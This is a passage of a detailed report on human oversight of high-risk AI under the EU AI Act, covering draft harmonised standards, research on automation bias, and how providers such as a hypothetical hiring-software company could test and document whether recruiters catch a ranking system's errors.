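Clause 6 divides the documentation into instructions for use, which go to the deployer, and technical documentation, which the provider keeps for the authorities. According to VDE, the assessment of the oversight measures belongs in the technical documentation under Annex IV of the Act. VDE also expected the standard to cover the instructions on the deployer's technical and organisational measures and on the competence of its overseers. The ranking company might use these instructions to specify the monthly sample, the number of alerts one recruiter can handle and the training a recruiter needs. The Act also requires providers of hiring software to enter the instructions in a public EU database, so a rejected applicant could read the instructions but not the technical documentation.

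Retrospective review also depends on good records. A recruiter who wants to know why the software ranked someone 300th needs the score, the version of the model and any changes colleagues made. Such records fall under the draft on logging, prEN 18229-1. The contents list for that draft in CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) includes events that help the deployer monitor the system and, for biometric systems, the people involved in the review.

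The logging draft refers to the standards on quality management and risk management and to an international logging standard, ISO/IEC 24970, but its list of essential references does not include the oversight draft. The logging draft may therefore not require a log entry each time a recruiter overrides a score, unless the provider finds that this helps with monitoring or another purpose of logging. The ranking company should record overrides anyway, because if recruiters keep moving the same kind of candidate up the list, the model is probably scoring them too low.

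The risk management draft refers to prEN 18229-1 by its old title, "Logging, transparency and human oversight". Since the split, that number has covered only logging, so a company that followed the reference would find no rules on oversight. The committee will presumably correct this before publication.

Commenters also had little time to compare the two drafts. In Germany, the enquiry on risk management began on 11 September 2026, according to DIN's *AI Risk Management* (2026), and comments on the oversight draft were due less than four weeks later. Together, the drafts cost at least €278.60.

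The least information is public about transparency, the subject of prEN 18229-2. StandICT.eu's abstract lists only terminology, concepts, requirements and guidance. Transparency and oversight are closely related, and they still shared a draft in March 2026, according to *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), a notice from ISS, the Serbian standards body. An explanation of a score helps the employer use the product properly, which is a matter of transparency, and helps the recruiter spot a mistake, which is a matter of oversight. The ranking company will probably write one explanation and cite it under both standards.

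### How the international guidance differs

ISO and IEC are working on their own document, ISO/IEC 42105, and have put out a version for comment titled "Guidance for human oversight of AI systems" (ISO/IEC, 2025). The main difference from the European draft is that it contains only guidance, so it can't give a presumption of conformity.

The European draft is mainly for providers, whereas the international text applies to all types of organisation and to the whole life cycle of an AI system, according to the scope of an earlier version (ISO/IEC, 2024). The international text extends ISO/IEC TS 8200, a technical specification on keeping automated AI systems controllable. An employer that wants to organise its recruiters' work may well find the international document more useful.

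The relationship between the international and European texts is clearer for logging than for oversight. Adam Leon Smith, who writes about AI standards, explains in *Two standards, one architecture* (2026) that ISO/IEC 24970 provides the technical specification for logging, while the European draft builds on it and connects it to the AI Act. He presents this as a deliberate way to avoid duplicating work. The public contents list doesn't show whether the oversight draft builds on ISO/IEC 42105 in the same way. Even if it does, ISO/IEC 42105 is a guide, which would be a weaker foundation than a technical specification.

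Companies that can't wait for either document can use national guidance. The *Human oversight guideline* (2025) from AESIA, Spain's AI supervisory agency, gives practical recommendations until the harmonised standards are ready. It refers readers to the old combined draft, and AESIA plans to update it as the standards develop.

### What an inspector could check

An inspector could check some of what the draft covers by examining the product itself, such as whether the recruiter can move a candidate up the list, or whether the steward's screen stays blank until two people have confirmed a match. The clauses on intervention functions and biometric identification are therefore the most likely to turn Article 14 into definite requirements, even if their wording turns out to be fairly general.

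For reaction time, overload and residual risk, the inspector would mostly compare the product with figures the provider had chosen. These figures are still useful, because a company that has written down "one hour" and "480 alerts" can't later claim it never thought about the matter, and an authority can ask where the figures came from. But two competing providers could choose very different figures and both follow the standard. The clause on automation bias could belong to either group, depending on whether it includes a test method and a minimum result.

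No standard could settle all of this. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) points out that one could extend a checklist for human oversight endlessly, for example by adding the skills an overseer needs or the maximum time they should spend on the task. Each addition would suit only some products. A two-hour limit might be wise for someone watching a live camera feed but pointless for a recruiter who checks five applications a day.

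The value of each clause to a provider also depends on Annex ZA. The equivalent table in the October 2025 draft on quality management marks one paragraph of the Act as "Not covered", and for another it grants the presumption of conformity only if the provider also uses a risk management system that complies with Article 9. A similar condition would make sense for human oversight, because so much of clause 5.2 depends on the provider's risk analysis. The ranking company would then need a compliant risk management system before it could rely on the oversight standard.

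## How well do human overseers catch an AI system's mistakes?

People catch some of an AI system's mistakes, but in many experiments they miss too many for human review alone to be a dependable safeguard. They also reject a good deal of correct advice. They seem to do better when they can quickly verify the system's output, as in some kinds of cancer screening, than in work like hiring, where a recruiter may never learn how a rejected candidate would have done. This research covers ordinary systems that do not actively conceal their mistakes.

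### Automation bias

Psychologists documented automation bias in aviation long before language models existed. The bias leads to two types of error.

People make an error of commission when they follow wrong advice despite evidence against it. For example, the ranking software puts a candidate in third place, and the recruiter invites them although their application clearly doesn't fit the job. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) cites a case from London in which police officers judged a live face recognition system's matches to be correct three times as often as they were. *Black Box Warning*, a paper on language models in medicine, cites a study of computer-read heart traces in which clinicians accepted a wrong diagnosis of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, in a quarter of cases.

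People make an error of omission when they fail to act because the system did not alert them. For example, hiring software might give a strong candidate a low score without marking the score as doubtful, so a recruiter never opens the application.

An employer has to deal with these errors in different ways. Showing the reasons for each score might help a recruiter reject a bad suggestion, because the recruiter is already looking at the candidate, but it doesn't help the candidate in 300th place whom nobody looks at. An employer that counts only how often recruiters reject bad suggestions will miss every error of omission.

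### Why rare mistakes are the hardest to notice

Suppose that 1 in 200 of the software's scores is badly wrong and a recruiter checks 40 scores a day. In an average week, the recruiter will check one bad score and 199 acceptable ones. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* points out that it is rational to turn to other tasks when a system is this reliable. If nothing bad happens for a while, people can slip into what the psychologists Parasuraman and Manzey called "learned carelessness".

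Even an alert recruiter makes mistakes. In an example with invented figures, the recruiter notices 80% of the AI system's wrong scores and mistakenly challenges 5% of the right ones.

| Out of 1,000 scores | If 100 are wrong | If 5 are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong scores the recruiter challenges | 80 | 4 |
| Right scores the recruiter challenges | 45 | About 50 |
| Share of challenges that are justified | 64% | About 7% |

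The recruiter is equally skilled in both columns. But with the better software, about 13 out of 14 challenges are unfounded, so a manager who looks at the figures will probably tell the recruiter to trust the ranking. The four candidates the recruiter would have rescued then lose that protection.

Rare mistakes are also hard to study. Researchers have to plant errors fairly often, because with one error in 200 they would need thousands of decisions to measure how often people catch them. But participants who encounter an error in every second case may become suspicious sooner than a recruiter who has used reliable software for a year. Laboratory studies may therefore overestimate how many errors people catch in everyday work.

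### Doctors who received wrong advice

In the summer of 2025, researchers in Pakistan tested whether training protects doctors from bad AI advice. According to *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, they recruited 44 doctors who had completed a 20-hour course on AI that included evaluating its output critically. Each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o, an OpenAI language model. The researchers gave half of the doctors the original recommendations and the other half a version with deliberate errors in three of the six.

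The doctors given flawed recommendations scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% in the other group. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points. Their first-choice diagnosis was right in 76.1% of cases, compared with 90.5% in the other group. These averages include the three cases without errors. If both groups did equally well on those three, the doctors given flawed recommendations were right in only about 62% of the cases where the recommendation was wrong.

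The doctors could choose whether to use ChatGPT, and about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician, a medical news service. The trial had no group that worked without AI, so it shows how much worse wrong advice is than correct advice, but not whether the doctors would have done better with no advice. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes an experiment with 223 healthcare professionals that did make that comparison. Correct advice helped a great deal, but wrong advice made people less accurate than they were on their own.

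*Doctrine as a Fixed Point* cites a trial in which 40 clinicians looked for torn knee ligaments on MRI scans, with and without AI. The researchers attributed 45.5% of the errors made with AI to automation bias, or trusting the AI too much. That figure is a share of the errors, so the clinicians could still have made fewer mistakes overall with AI than without it.

People are also poor judges of whether AI has helped them. In *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI*, a study of 185 medical students, accuracy improved for 65 students after they used AI, worsened for 26 and stayed the same for the rest. Both the students who improved and those who got worse rated the AI as more influential than did those whose accuracy stayed the same. They noticed that it had changed their minds, but apparently not whether it had made them more accurate. An employer therefore can't find out just by asking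 its recruiters whether they rely too much on the ranking.

### The Joint Research Centre's hiring experiment

The experiment closest to the ranking software comes from the JRC and involved 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*).

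The researchers had 528 members of the public play the applicants. The applicants added up numbers for five minutes, which stood in for a job, and decided how much of a loan to pay back. The researchers then trained AI models to predict how well each applicant would do. A "generic" version took gender and nationality into account, and a "fair" version left them out. Each professional then chose between applicants in 12 pairs, either alone or with a recommendation from one of the versions. The professionals earned more if an applicant they chose performed well.

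Without AI, the professionals favoured women. With the fair version, this preference disappeared. With the generic version, which strongly favoured men, they discriminated against women and Italian applicants, even though the researchers had warned them that relying on it might lead them to discriminate. The experiment had no group that used the generic version without the warning, so the warning may have reduced the discrimination, but it did not eliminate it.

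Yet the professionals often went against the AI's recommendation. Even when it graded one applicant two points higher overall, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, barely more often than chance. Most would have earned more by always following the recommendation. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore describe the result as algorithm aversion, the tendency to distrust an algorithm's advice, rather than automation bias.

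People can resist an AI system's advice and still make decisions that reflect its bias, because a small influence in the same direction, repeated over thousands of choices, is enough to disadvantage a group. Frequent overrides don't cancel this influence unless people override the discriminatory recommendations in particular. A high override rate at an employer is therefore weak evidence that its recruiters are catching mistakes.

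The professionals may also have seen little reason to correct the generic version. It predicted more accurately than the other version in the hiring task (91% against 85%), although the researchers did not check this on separate data. Someone paid for picking high performers therefore had no financial reason to ignore it. In follow-up interviews with 13 participants, people put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness and asked for better guidance on when to override the AI.

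Adding up numbers is not much like a real job, and the professionals saw only six characteristics of each applicant, while a recruiter who reads whole applications has more information. Still, the professionals came from the relevant fields and were making a similar kind of choice, and human review did not stop the discrimination.

### Where people and AI do better together

In 2024, Vaccaro and colleagues pooled the results of 106 experiments in *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful*. On average, people and AI working together did worse than the better of the two alone, and the losses were mainly in decision-making tasks. Combinations tended to do well when the person alone was more accurate than the AI. This is a problem for human oversight, because organisations often buy AI for tasks in which they expect it to outperform their staff.

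Results from recent medical trials are more favourable, at least for tasks that involve finding something in an image. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews a Swedish trial of breast cancer screening with almost 106,000 women. Radiologists supported by AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under the standard procedure, in which two radiologists read each scan. Their reading workload fell by 44%, and they were just as good at clearing healthy women. In a colonoscopy trial with 685 patients, doctors found adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, in 54.8% of patients with live AI support and 40.4% without it.

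These results are impressive, but they do not show that the doctors caught the AI's mistakes, because the gains may come mostly from the AI helping the doctors avoid their own. In smaller studies that Sánchez reviews, accuracy fell sharply when the AI made a wrong suggestion or missed a cancer.

Results for open-ended diagnosis are less encouraging. In a randomised trial in the same review, doctors with access to GPT-4 scored 76% and doctors without it 74%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The model alone scored 92%, so the doctors made little use of a tool that was better at diagnosis than they were.

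The difference between these tasks may be partly due to how easily a doctor can check the advice. When software marks a spot during a colonoscopy, the doctor can look at it immediately. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that people defer to AI more when its output is harder to verify. Hiring is difficult in this respect because the recruiter can check whether the software read an application correctly, but not how the candidate would have done in the job.

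There is some evidence of good oversight in everyday work. Green, though sceptical overall, cites an evaluation in which staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of a child welfare tool's errors. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* describes a trial with real patients in which researchers tested whether doctors were simply adopting a chatbot's assessments. A classifier could hardly distinguish the notes of doctors who had the chatbot's help from those of doctors who did not. This suggests that the doctors were not simply copying the chatbot, but it does not show that they caught its mistakes, because the notes would also look alike if the chatbot had made few mistakes or the doctors had ignored it.

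Relying on AI can also make people worse at the task they are supposed to check. Doctors performing colonoscopies without AI found adenomas in 28.4% of patients before their units began using it routinely, and in 22.4% afterwards. This was a single before-and-after study, so something else may have caused the drop. If the effect is real, a recruiter who has relied on AI rankings for years may be less able to recognise a bad ranking than a new colleague would be.

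### Warnings, explanations and training

The simplest remedy is a warning, but the JRC's experiment suggests that it isn't enough. Training has a mixed record. The doctors in Pakistan still followed bad advice after 20 hours of training, and Green cites research in which training reduced automation bias without eliminating it. The content of the training probably matters. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* cites evidence that people get better at spotting a system's errors if they encountered such errors in training, which is a good reason to include real examples of bad rankings in the training material.

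Lawmakers favor explanations, but these can make oversight worse. Green cites experiments in which explanations did not help people make better use of an algorithm's predictions, and some in which explanations made people trust wrong recommendations more. A recruiter who reads "low score due to limited leadership experience" may accept the score because the explanation sounds reasonable, without checking whether the candidate once ran a department. An explanation would be more useful if it pointed to the relevant passage in the application, which the recruiter could check in a few seconds.

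A more promising idea is to have people make a preliminary decision before they see the AI's. This protects them from anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first number one sees. Experiments suggest that it somewhat reduces over-reliance, though users like such systems less. It also takes a lot of time, and a recruiter who judges all 400 applications first has no need for the software. The employer could instead ask for independent judgements on a random sample of 20, including some from the bottom of the list, and compare them with the AI's scores.

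In another design, the system produces a set of possible answers for each case that very probably includes the right one. If the set contains only one answer, the system decides by itself. Otherwise, a person chooses from the set. In some tasks, people who could choose only from the set were more accurate. This design directs people's attention to cases where the system is uncertain, but nobody reviews the cases where it is confident and wrong.

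*On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) turns such findings into questions for providers of hiring systems. They include whether the design makes users slow down and think, whether the system hands over cases it can't assess well, and whether more than one person oversees each case. The questions are sensible, but a provider could answer yes to all of them without knowing how many bad rankings its customers' recruiters miss.

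### Four conditions for effective oversight

Sarah Sterz and her colleagues, who work in computer science, psychology, law and philosophy, argue in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* that the main purpose of oversight is to reduce risk. They say a person can do this effectively if and only if four conditions hold.

| Condition | What the overseer needs | How a recruiter could lack it |
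|---|---|---|
| Causal power | The ability to change the system or its effects | The recruiter moves a candidate up, but the employer sends invitations from the original list |
| Epistemic access | Enough knowledge of the situation, including the risk and how to reduce it | The recruiter sees a low score but not that the software ignored a foreign degree |
| Self-control | The ability to choose an action and carry it out, which includes staying attentive | The recruiter has read 150 applications since the morning and can no longer concentrate |
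| Fitting intentions | The will to reduce the risk | The recruiter gets a bonus for filling vacancies quickly |

This helps explain why single remedies fall short. A better explanation improves epistemic access, but it doesn't help a recruiter who is exhausted or whose boss ignores every correction. The professionals in the JRC's experiment could choose whomever they liked and knew that the generic version might discriminate, so they had causal power and at least some epistemic access, but their intentions may have been the problem. Sterz and colleagues describe a similar conflict in hiring, where one manager has to both invite the best candidates and prevent unfairness.

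Some measures can help meet one condition while undermining another. If recruiters have to justify every override in writing, they may think more carefully, but they may also leave a bad ranking alone to avoid the paperwork. An employer could avoid this by asking for reasons in randomly selected cases, whether or not the recruiter agreed with the software.

According to the paper, anyone who meets the first three conditions is also morally responsible for the outcome. *Don't blame me* (2026) reports an experiment that fits this idea, in which participants oversaw a drone that crashed. Those without a meaningful choice felt they knew less and had less to do with the crash than those with one. Giving someone the title of overseer without real options may therefore weaken their sense of responsibility as well as their control.

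*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) adds advice from research on job design, such as making the overseer's contribution feel meaningful. It acknowledges that no interface can stop a person with bad intentions, but says a satisfying job might make good intentions more likely.

The conditions help identify weak points in oversight, but they can't replace testing whether overseers catch mistakes. Sterz and colleagues leave open how much knowledge is "sufficient" because it depends on the situation. An employer may be able to learn whether its recruiters know enough only by testing whether they notice bad rankings.

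### Awareness is the wrong target

Article 14 requires that overseers be able to remain aware of automation bias. In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, the legal scholars Johann Laux and Hannah Ruschemeier say they believe this is the first provision of EU law to name a cognitive bias. They find singling out this bias somewhat arbitrary, since overseers are also prone to others, including algorithm aversion.

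Laux and Ruschemeier mainly criticise the AI Act for requiring awareness of automation bias, when the causes of that bias include screen design, workload and tiredness. An employer that halves the number of applications each recruiter reviews may reduce the bias without making anybody more aware of it. Laux and Ruschemeier see a considerable risk that providers will treat notifying people as enough to meet the duty. They argue that because Article 14 requires effective oversight, providers should have to take measures that make the bias less likely, and that employers share this duty for the causes they control.

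A provider worried about automation bias could show so many warnings about its own scores that recruiters start to reject accurate ones. The provider would look careful, but the additional mistakes would harm the employer and the applicants. Professionals in the JRC's experiment already ignored much of the advice, which suggests that this is a realistic concern.

The duty is also hard to enforce, because a single bad decision doesn't prove that the recruiter was biased, and often nobody knows what the right decision would have been. Counting the errors a recruiter missed requires agreement on what an error is. Laux and Ruschemeier give the example of a provider that considers a selection fair if the rate for women is at least 80% of the rate for men. If an employer invites three out of ten women and four out of ten men, the ratio is 75%, which is unfair by the provider's rule. The employer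 may still consider the selection fair, and a court applying discrimination law might use a different criterion.

Laux and Ruschemeier propose that the harmonised standards refer to the current state of research on automation bias, and ideally on how people interact with AI in general. Providers would then have to keep up with the evidence, perhaps with a checklist that psychologists have verified. This would be better than a warning label, but the Commission's request doesn't oblige the committee to take account of research still at an experimental stage. The oversight draft's clause on testing for automation bias may be more useful, if it requires a proper test.

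### Who gets the blame?

Ben Green, of the University of Michigan, examined 41 laws, guidelines and other documents that call for human oversight of government algorithms. He argued that people can't reliably do what these policies expect of them, and that the policies therefore make faulty algorithms look acceptable without making them safe.

Green's example from the courts is the 2016 case of Eric Loomis in Wisconsin. The state's supreme court was worried about errors and bias in COMPAS, software that predicts whether defendants will reoffend, but it allowed judges to consider the scores in sentencing as long as they used their own discretion. Green objects that judges often depart from such scores in ways that are harsher and racially biased. He argues that if the court did not trust the software by itself, it had little evidence that adding a judge would make it trustworthy.

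Human oversight can also shift blame onto the overseers. After Detroit police arrested a man because of a false face recognition match, the companies behind the system and the police chief blamed the officers. The chief cited sloppy investigative work but also admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. The officers should have investigated properly, but the leaders who bought and kept such a system were arguably more responsible.

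The same could happen with the ranking software. If a rejected applicant complains, the provider can point out that a recruiter had the power to override the score, and the employer can say that the recruiter had been trained. The recruiter might be blamed both for slowing the process by overriding too often and for missing a mistake.

Green would require public agencies to justify using an algorithm at all, to show evidence that the proposed oversight works, and to get public approval before adopting the algorithm. He would ban some uses, including face recognition by the police, because better oversight would only make an unjust system harder to challenge.

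His argument is strong for the systems he discusses but weaker as a general verdict. By human oversight he means a person's judgement at the moment of a particular decision, whereas the AI Act also requires providers to manage risks and make their systems accurate. The cancer screening trials show that people working with AI can achieve better results than people alone. They also support his demand for evidence, because researchers compared the combination with the existing procedure in tens of thousands of women instead of assuming that a radiologist would catch the software's mistakes.

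## Who checks that the oversight works, and by what test?

Before the ranking software goes on sale, only the company that made it has to check its human oversight. The AI Act requires a conformity assessment to establish whether a high-risk system meets the Act's requirements, but for most uses the provider carries it out. Outside bodies assess some biometric systems, as well as products such as medical devices that often need independent approval anyway.

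### Who assesses the product before sale

According to the European Commission's *Article 43*, providers must themselves assess the systems in points 2 to 8 of Annex III, which include those for hiring, credit and most police uses. The Act calls this self-assessment "internal control".

artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex VI* sets out the procedure in three steps. The provider verifies that its quality management system, meaning its procedures for designing, testing and monitoring products, complies with the Act. It examines its own technical documentation to assess whether the product meets the requirements, including Article 14. It also checks that the design process and the plans for monitoring match that documentation. The provider then signs a declaration of conformity and adds the CE mark, and it could do all of this without observing any recruiters using the software.

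| Type of system | Who assesses it |
|---|---|
| Hiring, credit and other uses in points 2 to 8 of Annex III | The provider |
| Biometric systems whose provider has fully applied harmonised standards or common specifications | The provider or a notified body, as the provider prefers |
| Biometric systems for which standards are missing, restricted or only partly applied | A notified body |
| Medical devices and other products under older safety laws | Whoever the older law names, often a notified body |

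A notified body is an independent organisation that a member state has authorised to assess products. It can demand further tests and, if the provider's tests don't satisfy it, run its own. If the customer is a police, immigration or asylum authority, a market surveillance authority takes the notified body's place. The same authority would then both approve a face recognition system for the police and supervise it afterwards.

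Smith's *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence* presents assessment by a notified body as the rule for biometric identification. That is right for now, because the Commission has cited only the standard on quality management. Once it cites the others, including the one on oversight, a company that supplies face recognition to football clubs could follow them and assess its own product, and nobody outside the company would have to examine it before it goes on sale.

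### The file on oversight

Annex IV of the Act lists what the technical documentation must contain. The provider must assess and describe the oversight measures needed under Article 14, including those that help deployers interpret the system's output. The documentation must also include test reports, dated and signed by the people responsible. Article 18 requires the provider to keep the documentation for ten years after the system goes on the market.

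National authorities can demand the documentation with a reasoned request, and a notified body sees it if one is involved. Public bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as equality bodies, can also obtain it. The employer and the applicants have no right to see it, although the employer could ask for the test results in its contract.

"Assess" can mean different things here. The ranking company could report how many bad rankings 40 recruiters had found. It could also write two pages explaining why a reorder button and a training video are sufficient, which Annex IV doesn't clearly rule out.

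### Checklist or experiment

Markus Langer, Veronika Lazar and Kevin Baum, two researchers and an official at Germany's Federal Office for Information Security, compare these approaches in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*

An auditor using a checklist confirms that certain measures are in place, such as a stop button, adequate training for the overseers, and a warning to them about automation bias. Companies already know this kind of audit from other fields. It is quick, and two auditors will usually reach the same answer. But a company can pass it even if its recruiters miss most of the bad rankings.

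An empirical test has overseers use the system for a set time and measures whether they detect wrong outputs, intervene when necessary and correct the outputs accurately. It can also compare designs, for example by giving half the recruiters an explanation of each score and the other half none. Of the two methods, only this one measures whether people can oversee the system effectively, as Article 14(1) requires.

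The paper gives several reasons why companies might avoid such tests. The tests require people trained in psychology or in how humans use computers, and small firms rarely employ any. A test result from hiring may not apply to credit scoring, or even to another employer. Nobody has settled how often to repeat a test, although a software update or a change of staff could invalidate the old result. One study is also seldom enough to show that a feature such as explanations helps with oversight.

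Langer and his co-authors suggest combining the methods, for instance by adding an experiment when a checklist does not give clear enough results. That trigger seems wrong, because the ranking company's checklist could clearly show a button, a manual and a training record for every recruiter, and still mislead. It would be better to require an experiment whenever the provider relies on human review to reduce a serious risk, and to use the checklist for everything else.

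Their warning about companies justifying a design afterwards is more persuasive. Without concrete standards, almost any form of oversight could count as compliant, and a company being audited can always explain why its own was the best possible. This is harder if the company has to write down its pass mark before the test.

### A worked test for the ranking software

All the figures in this example are invented. The ranking company wants to know whether recruiters notice its software's mistakes, so it finds participants among its customers and gives them the training its manual prescribes.

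| Part of the test | Choice |
|---|---|
| Overseers | 40 recruiters, none employed by the provider |
| Task | One vacancy with 60 scored applications, to finish in two hours |
| Planted errors | Six per recruiter: three weak candidates scored high, three strong candidates scored low |
| Chances to catch an error | 40 × 6 = 240 |
| Pass mark | At least 70% of planted errors caught, even at the lower end of the margin of error |
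| False alarms | Recruiters may change no more than 10% of the correct scores |

If checking an application takes three minutes, the recruiters can check only 40 of the 60 in two hours, so they have to choose which ones to open, as they would at work. A test that made them read every application would hide the product's main weakness, which is that nobody looks at the bottom of the list.

The company also needs to know which scores are wrong. It could ask three experienced recruiters to rate the applications without seeing any scores, keep those on which all three agree, and then alter six scores. This works for plain mistakes but less well for unfairness, because fairness has several definitions and no ranking can satisfy them all.

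Suppose the 40 recruiters catch 180 of the 240 errors, or 75%. The usual 95% margin of error would be 1.96 × √(0.75 × 0.25 ÷ 240), or about 5.5 percentage points, but that formula assumes the 240 results are independent. They are not, because a careful recruiter will catch most of their six errors and a hurried one hardly any. The 240 results from 40 people therefore contain less information than one result each from 240 people. If they contain only half as much information, the 240 in the formula becomes 120 and the margin grows to about 7.7 points.

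The true rate could plausibly lie between 67% and 83%. The product fails because the lower end is below the 70% pass mark, although a company that looked only at the average would have announced a pass. The 40 recruiters would have to catch 186 errors for the product to pass. If the rate stayed at 75%, the company would need about 100 recruiters to show that the true rate was above 70%.

The average can also hide a bad result. The recruiters might have caught 108 of the 120 weak candidates with high scores (90%), but only 72 of the 120 strong candidates with low scores (60%). The employer would then be much better protected than the applicants. Separate pass marks for the two kinds of error would reveal this, though each would have a wider margin because it would be based on half the data.

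The limit on false alarms exists because a recruiter who distrusted every score would find many errors but make the software useless. In this test, the participants see 2,160 correct scores in total and may change up to 216 of them.

Whether 70% is the right pass mark depends on what happens to the candidates whose wrong scores nobody catches. If the software scores five in every 100 strong candidates far too low, and recruiters find 60% of these cases, two in every 100 strong candidates still don't get a fair chance. The provider should first decide how many such losses are acceptable, then set the pass mark accordingly. Recruiters will probably catch a smaller share of errors in everyday work, where they are rarer than in the test.

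The test takes 80 hours of recruiters' time, or 200 hours with 100 participants, which a company that sells software across Europe can afford. Finding the participants, hiring someone to design the test properly and repeating it after updates would cost more. If the model changed every month, repeating the test each time would take 960 hours of recruiters' time a year, so the company could reasonably reserve the full test for major changes and use smaller tests in between.

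### No official pass mark

No published requirement sets a figure like the 70% in this example. Neither Article 14 nor the Commission's standardisation request contains one. The public table of contents of the oversight draft lists a clause on testing for automation bias but gives no figure.

Article 9 of the Act comes closest to requiring a test of oversight. Providers must test high-risk systems before sale against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" they defined beforehand, and the testing must ensure that the system meets the Act's requirements. Since human oversight is one of those requirements, there is a good argument that the ranking company has to define a threshold for it. But the company chooses the threshold, and it could argue that the appropriate metric for oversight is whether the stop button works.

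A provider that wants an official opinion on its test could use a regulatory sandbox, a supervised programme for trying out AI systems. Under Article 57, as reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), every member state must have at least one, alone or jointly with others, by 2 August 2027. The supervising authority gives the provider an exit report, which market surveillance authorities and notified bodies must take "positively into account". A provider that follows the agreed plan and the authority's guidance in good faith can't be fined under the Act for what happens in the sandbox, but it remains liable for damage to third parties.

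The sandbox would be a good place for the ranking company to agree on a pass mark with an authority before running the test. But the agreement would be only between those two, and another authority might accept 50%.

### What EN 18286 adds

EN 18286, the quality management standard that the Commission has already cited, sets out how a provider should organise work like this. According to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*, CEN and CENELEC adopted it on 12 July 2026, and it became applicable on 14 October, when the Official Journal published Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes it as a standard that is not specific to any sector and belongs to a broader set of related standards.

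The details below come from the enquiry draft of October 2025. That draft failed its vote, so the final text may differ.

In the draft, "quality" means compliance with the Act, not customer satisfaction, which Smith says surprises many people. The provider must translate the law into requirements for its product, explicitly including requirements for human oversight. These must be complete, unambiguous and possible to verify or validate. "The recruiter can oversee the ranking" would probably be too vague. "Trained recruiters catch at least 70% of planted errors within two hours" would qualify, but so would "the screen has a button for reordering the list", which doesn't test whether recruiters catch errors.

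CEN-CENELEC's draft standard requires reproducible tests and documented test plans, with "numerical limits, ranges or other suitable and verifiable measures" for accepting the results. This makes it harder to invent a pass mark after the tests. But the provider sets the limits, and "other suitable and verifiable measures" leaves room for a yes-or-no check. The draft refers to a companion standard for methods of testing accuracy, but not to one for testing oversight.

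A harmonised standard is supposed to leave no room for arbitrary choices. But a provider that can choose a pass mark of 50% or 90% has a lot of freedom, unless it has to justify the figure in its risk analysis.

The draft also recommends that providers consider consulting the people affected. In its example, a company that develops a system to recruit or manage workers should talk to workers and their representatives to find out which effects to investigate. They might suggest planting errors that the engineers hadn't thought of, such as a low score for someone who changed careers at 50.

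Following EN 18286 does not give a company the presumption of conformity for human oversight. The draft's Annex ZA covers the articles on quality management and post-market monitoring, and one sentence on technical documentation, but not Article 14, which requires human oversight. An employer that sees "complies with EN 18286" in a brochure learns that the provider has procedures for testing oversight, but not the results of those tests.

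### Checks after release

A test before sale can't show how recruiters will behave after a year of reliable rankings, so the Act also requires post-market monitoring. The provider must collect and analyse information on its product's performance for as long as customers use it. Under the EN 18286 draft, this monitoring must be "active and systematic", so the provider can't just wait for complaints. The draft also requires the provider to track whether its measures against risk are working and to use feedback from people the system affects.

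The company that sells the ranking software usually can't see how recruiters use it in a customer's office. When it can't, the draft requires it to include appropriate monitoring requirements in the instructions for use if they are necessary to reduce risk. For example, employers could add a few test applications with wrong scores to the list each month and report how many their recruiters caught. Airport security uses the same idea when it projects images of fictitious weapons onto luggage scanner screens. The software would have to remove the test applications before interview invitations went out.

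The provider must also define what counts as a breach of its quality objectives, which could be a single event, several events within a set period or a gradual decline. The ranking company might decide to investigate whenever an employer's recruiters miss more than half of the test cases two months in a row.

Stricter rules apply to serious incidents, which include deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, major disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of legal obligations that protect fundamental rights. The provider must tell the authorities as soon as it has established a link, or a reasonable likelihood of one, between the incident and its system. The deadline is two days if the incident disrupts critical infrastructure, ten if someone has died, and 15 in other cases. The provider may send an incomplete report first.

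The employer often has to start this process because it will hear of a problem before the provider does. It has to report serious incidents, and it has to suspend use if it has reason to believe the software presents a risk even when recruiters follow the instructions. The EN 18286 draft requires the provider to have procedures for both. Suspending the ranking software means going back to reading applications by hand, perhaps in the middle of a recruitment drive, so an employer will be tempted to wait for more evidence.

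Incident reporting works best when harm is visible. If a medical device injures a patient, somebody will probably ask why. If hiring software ranks a strong candidate 300th and no recruiter opens the application, nobody knows there is anything to report. Evidence that the software systematically marks down women would probably count as a serious incident, but someone would first have to compile the figures.

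Market surveillance authorities, the national offices that enforce product law, can at any time demand a product's technical file, inspect a company without notice, and order it to correct a product or take it off the market. Under Article 99 of the Act, a provider or deployer that breaches its duties risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For smaller firms, the limit is the lower of the two.

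### Does self-assessment reward paperwork?

A company that assesses itself has a reason to prefer the checklist to an experiment. An experiment costs money and might produce a bad result, which then stays in the file for ten years, where an authority can find it. The checklist avoids that risk, so a provider that tests its oversight and honestly reports the result could end up with a worse-looking file than one that only writes a confident description.

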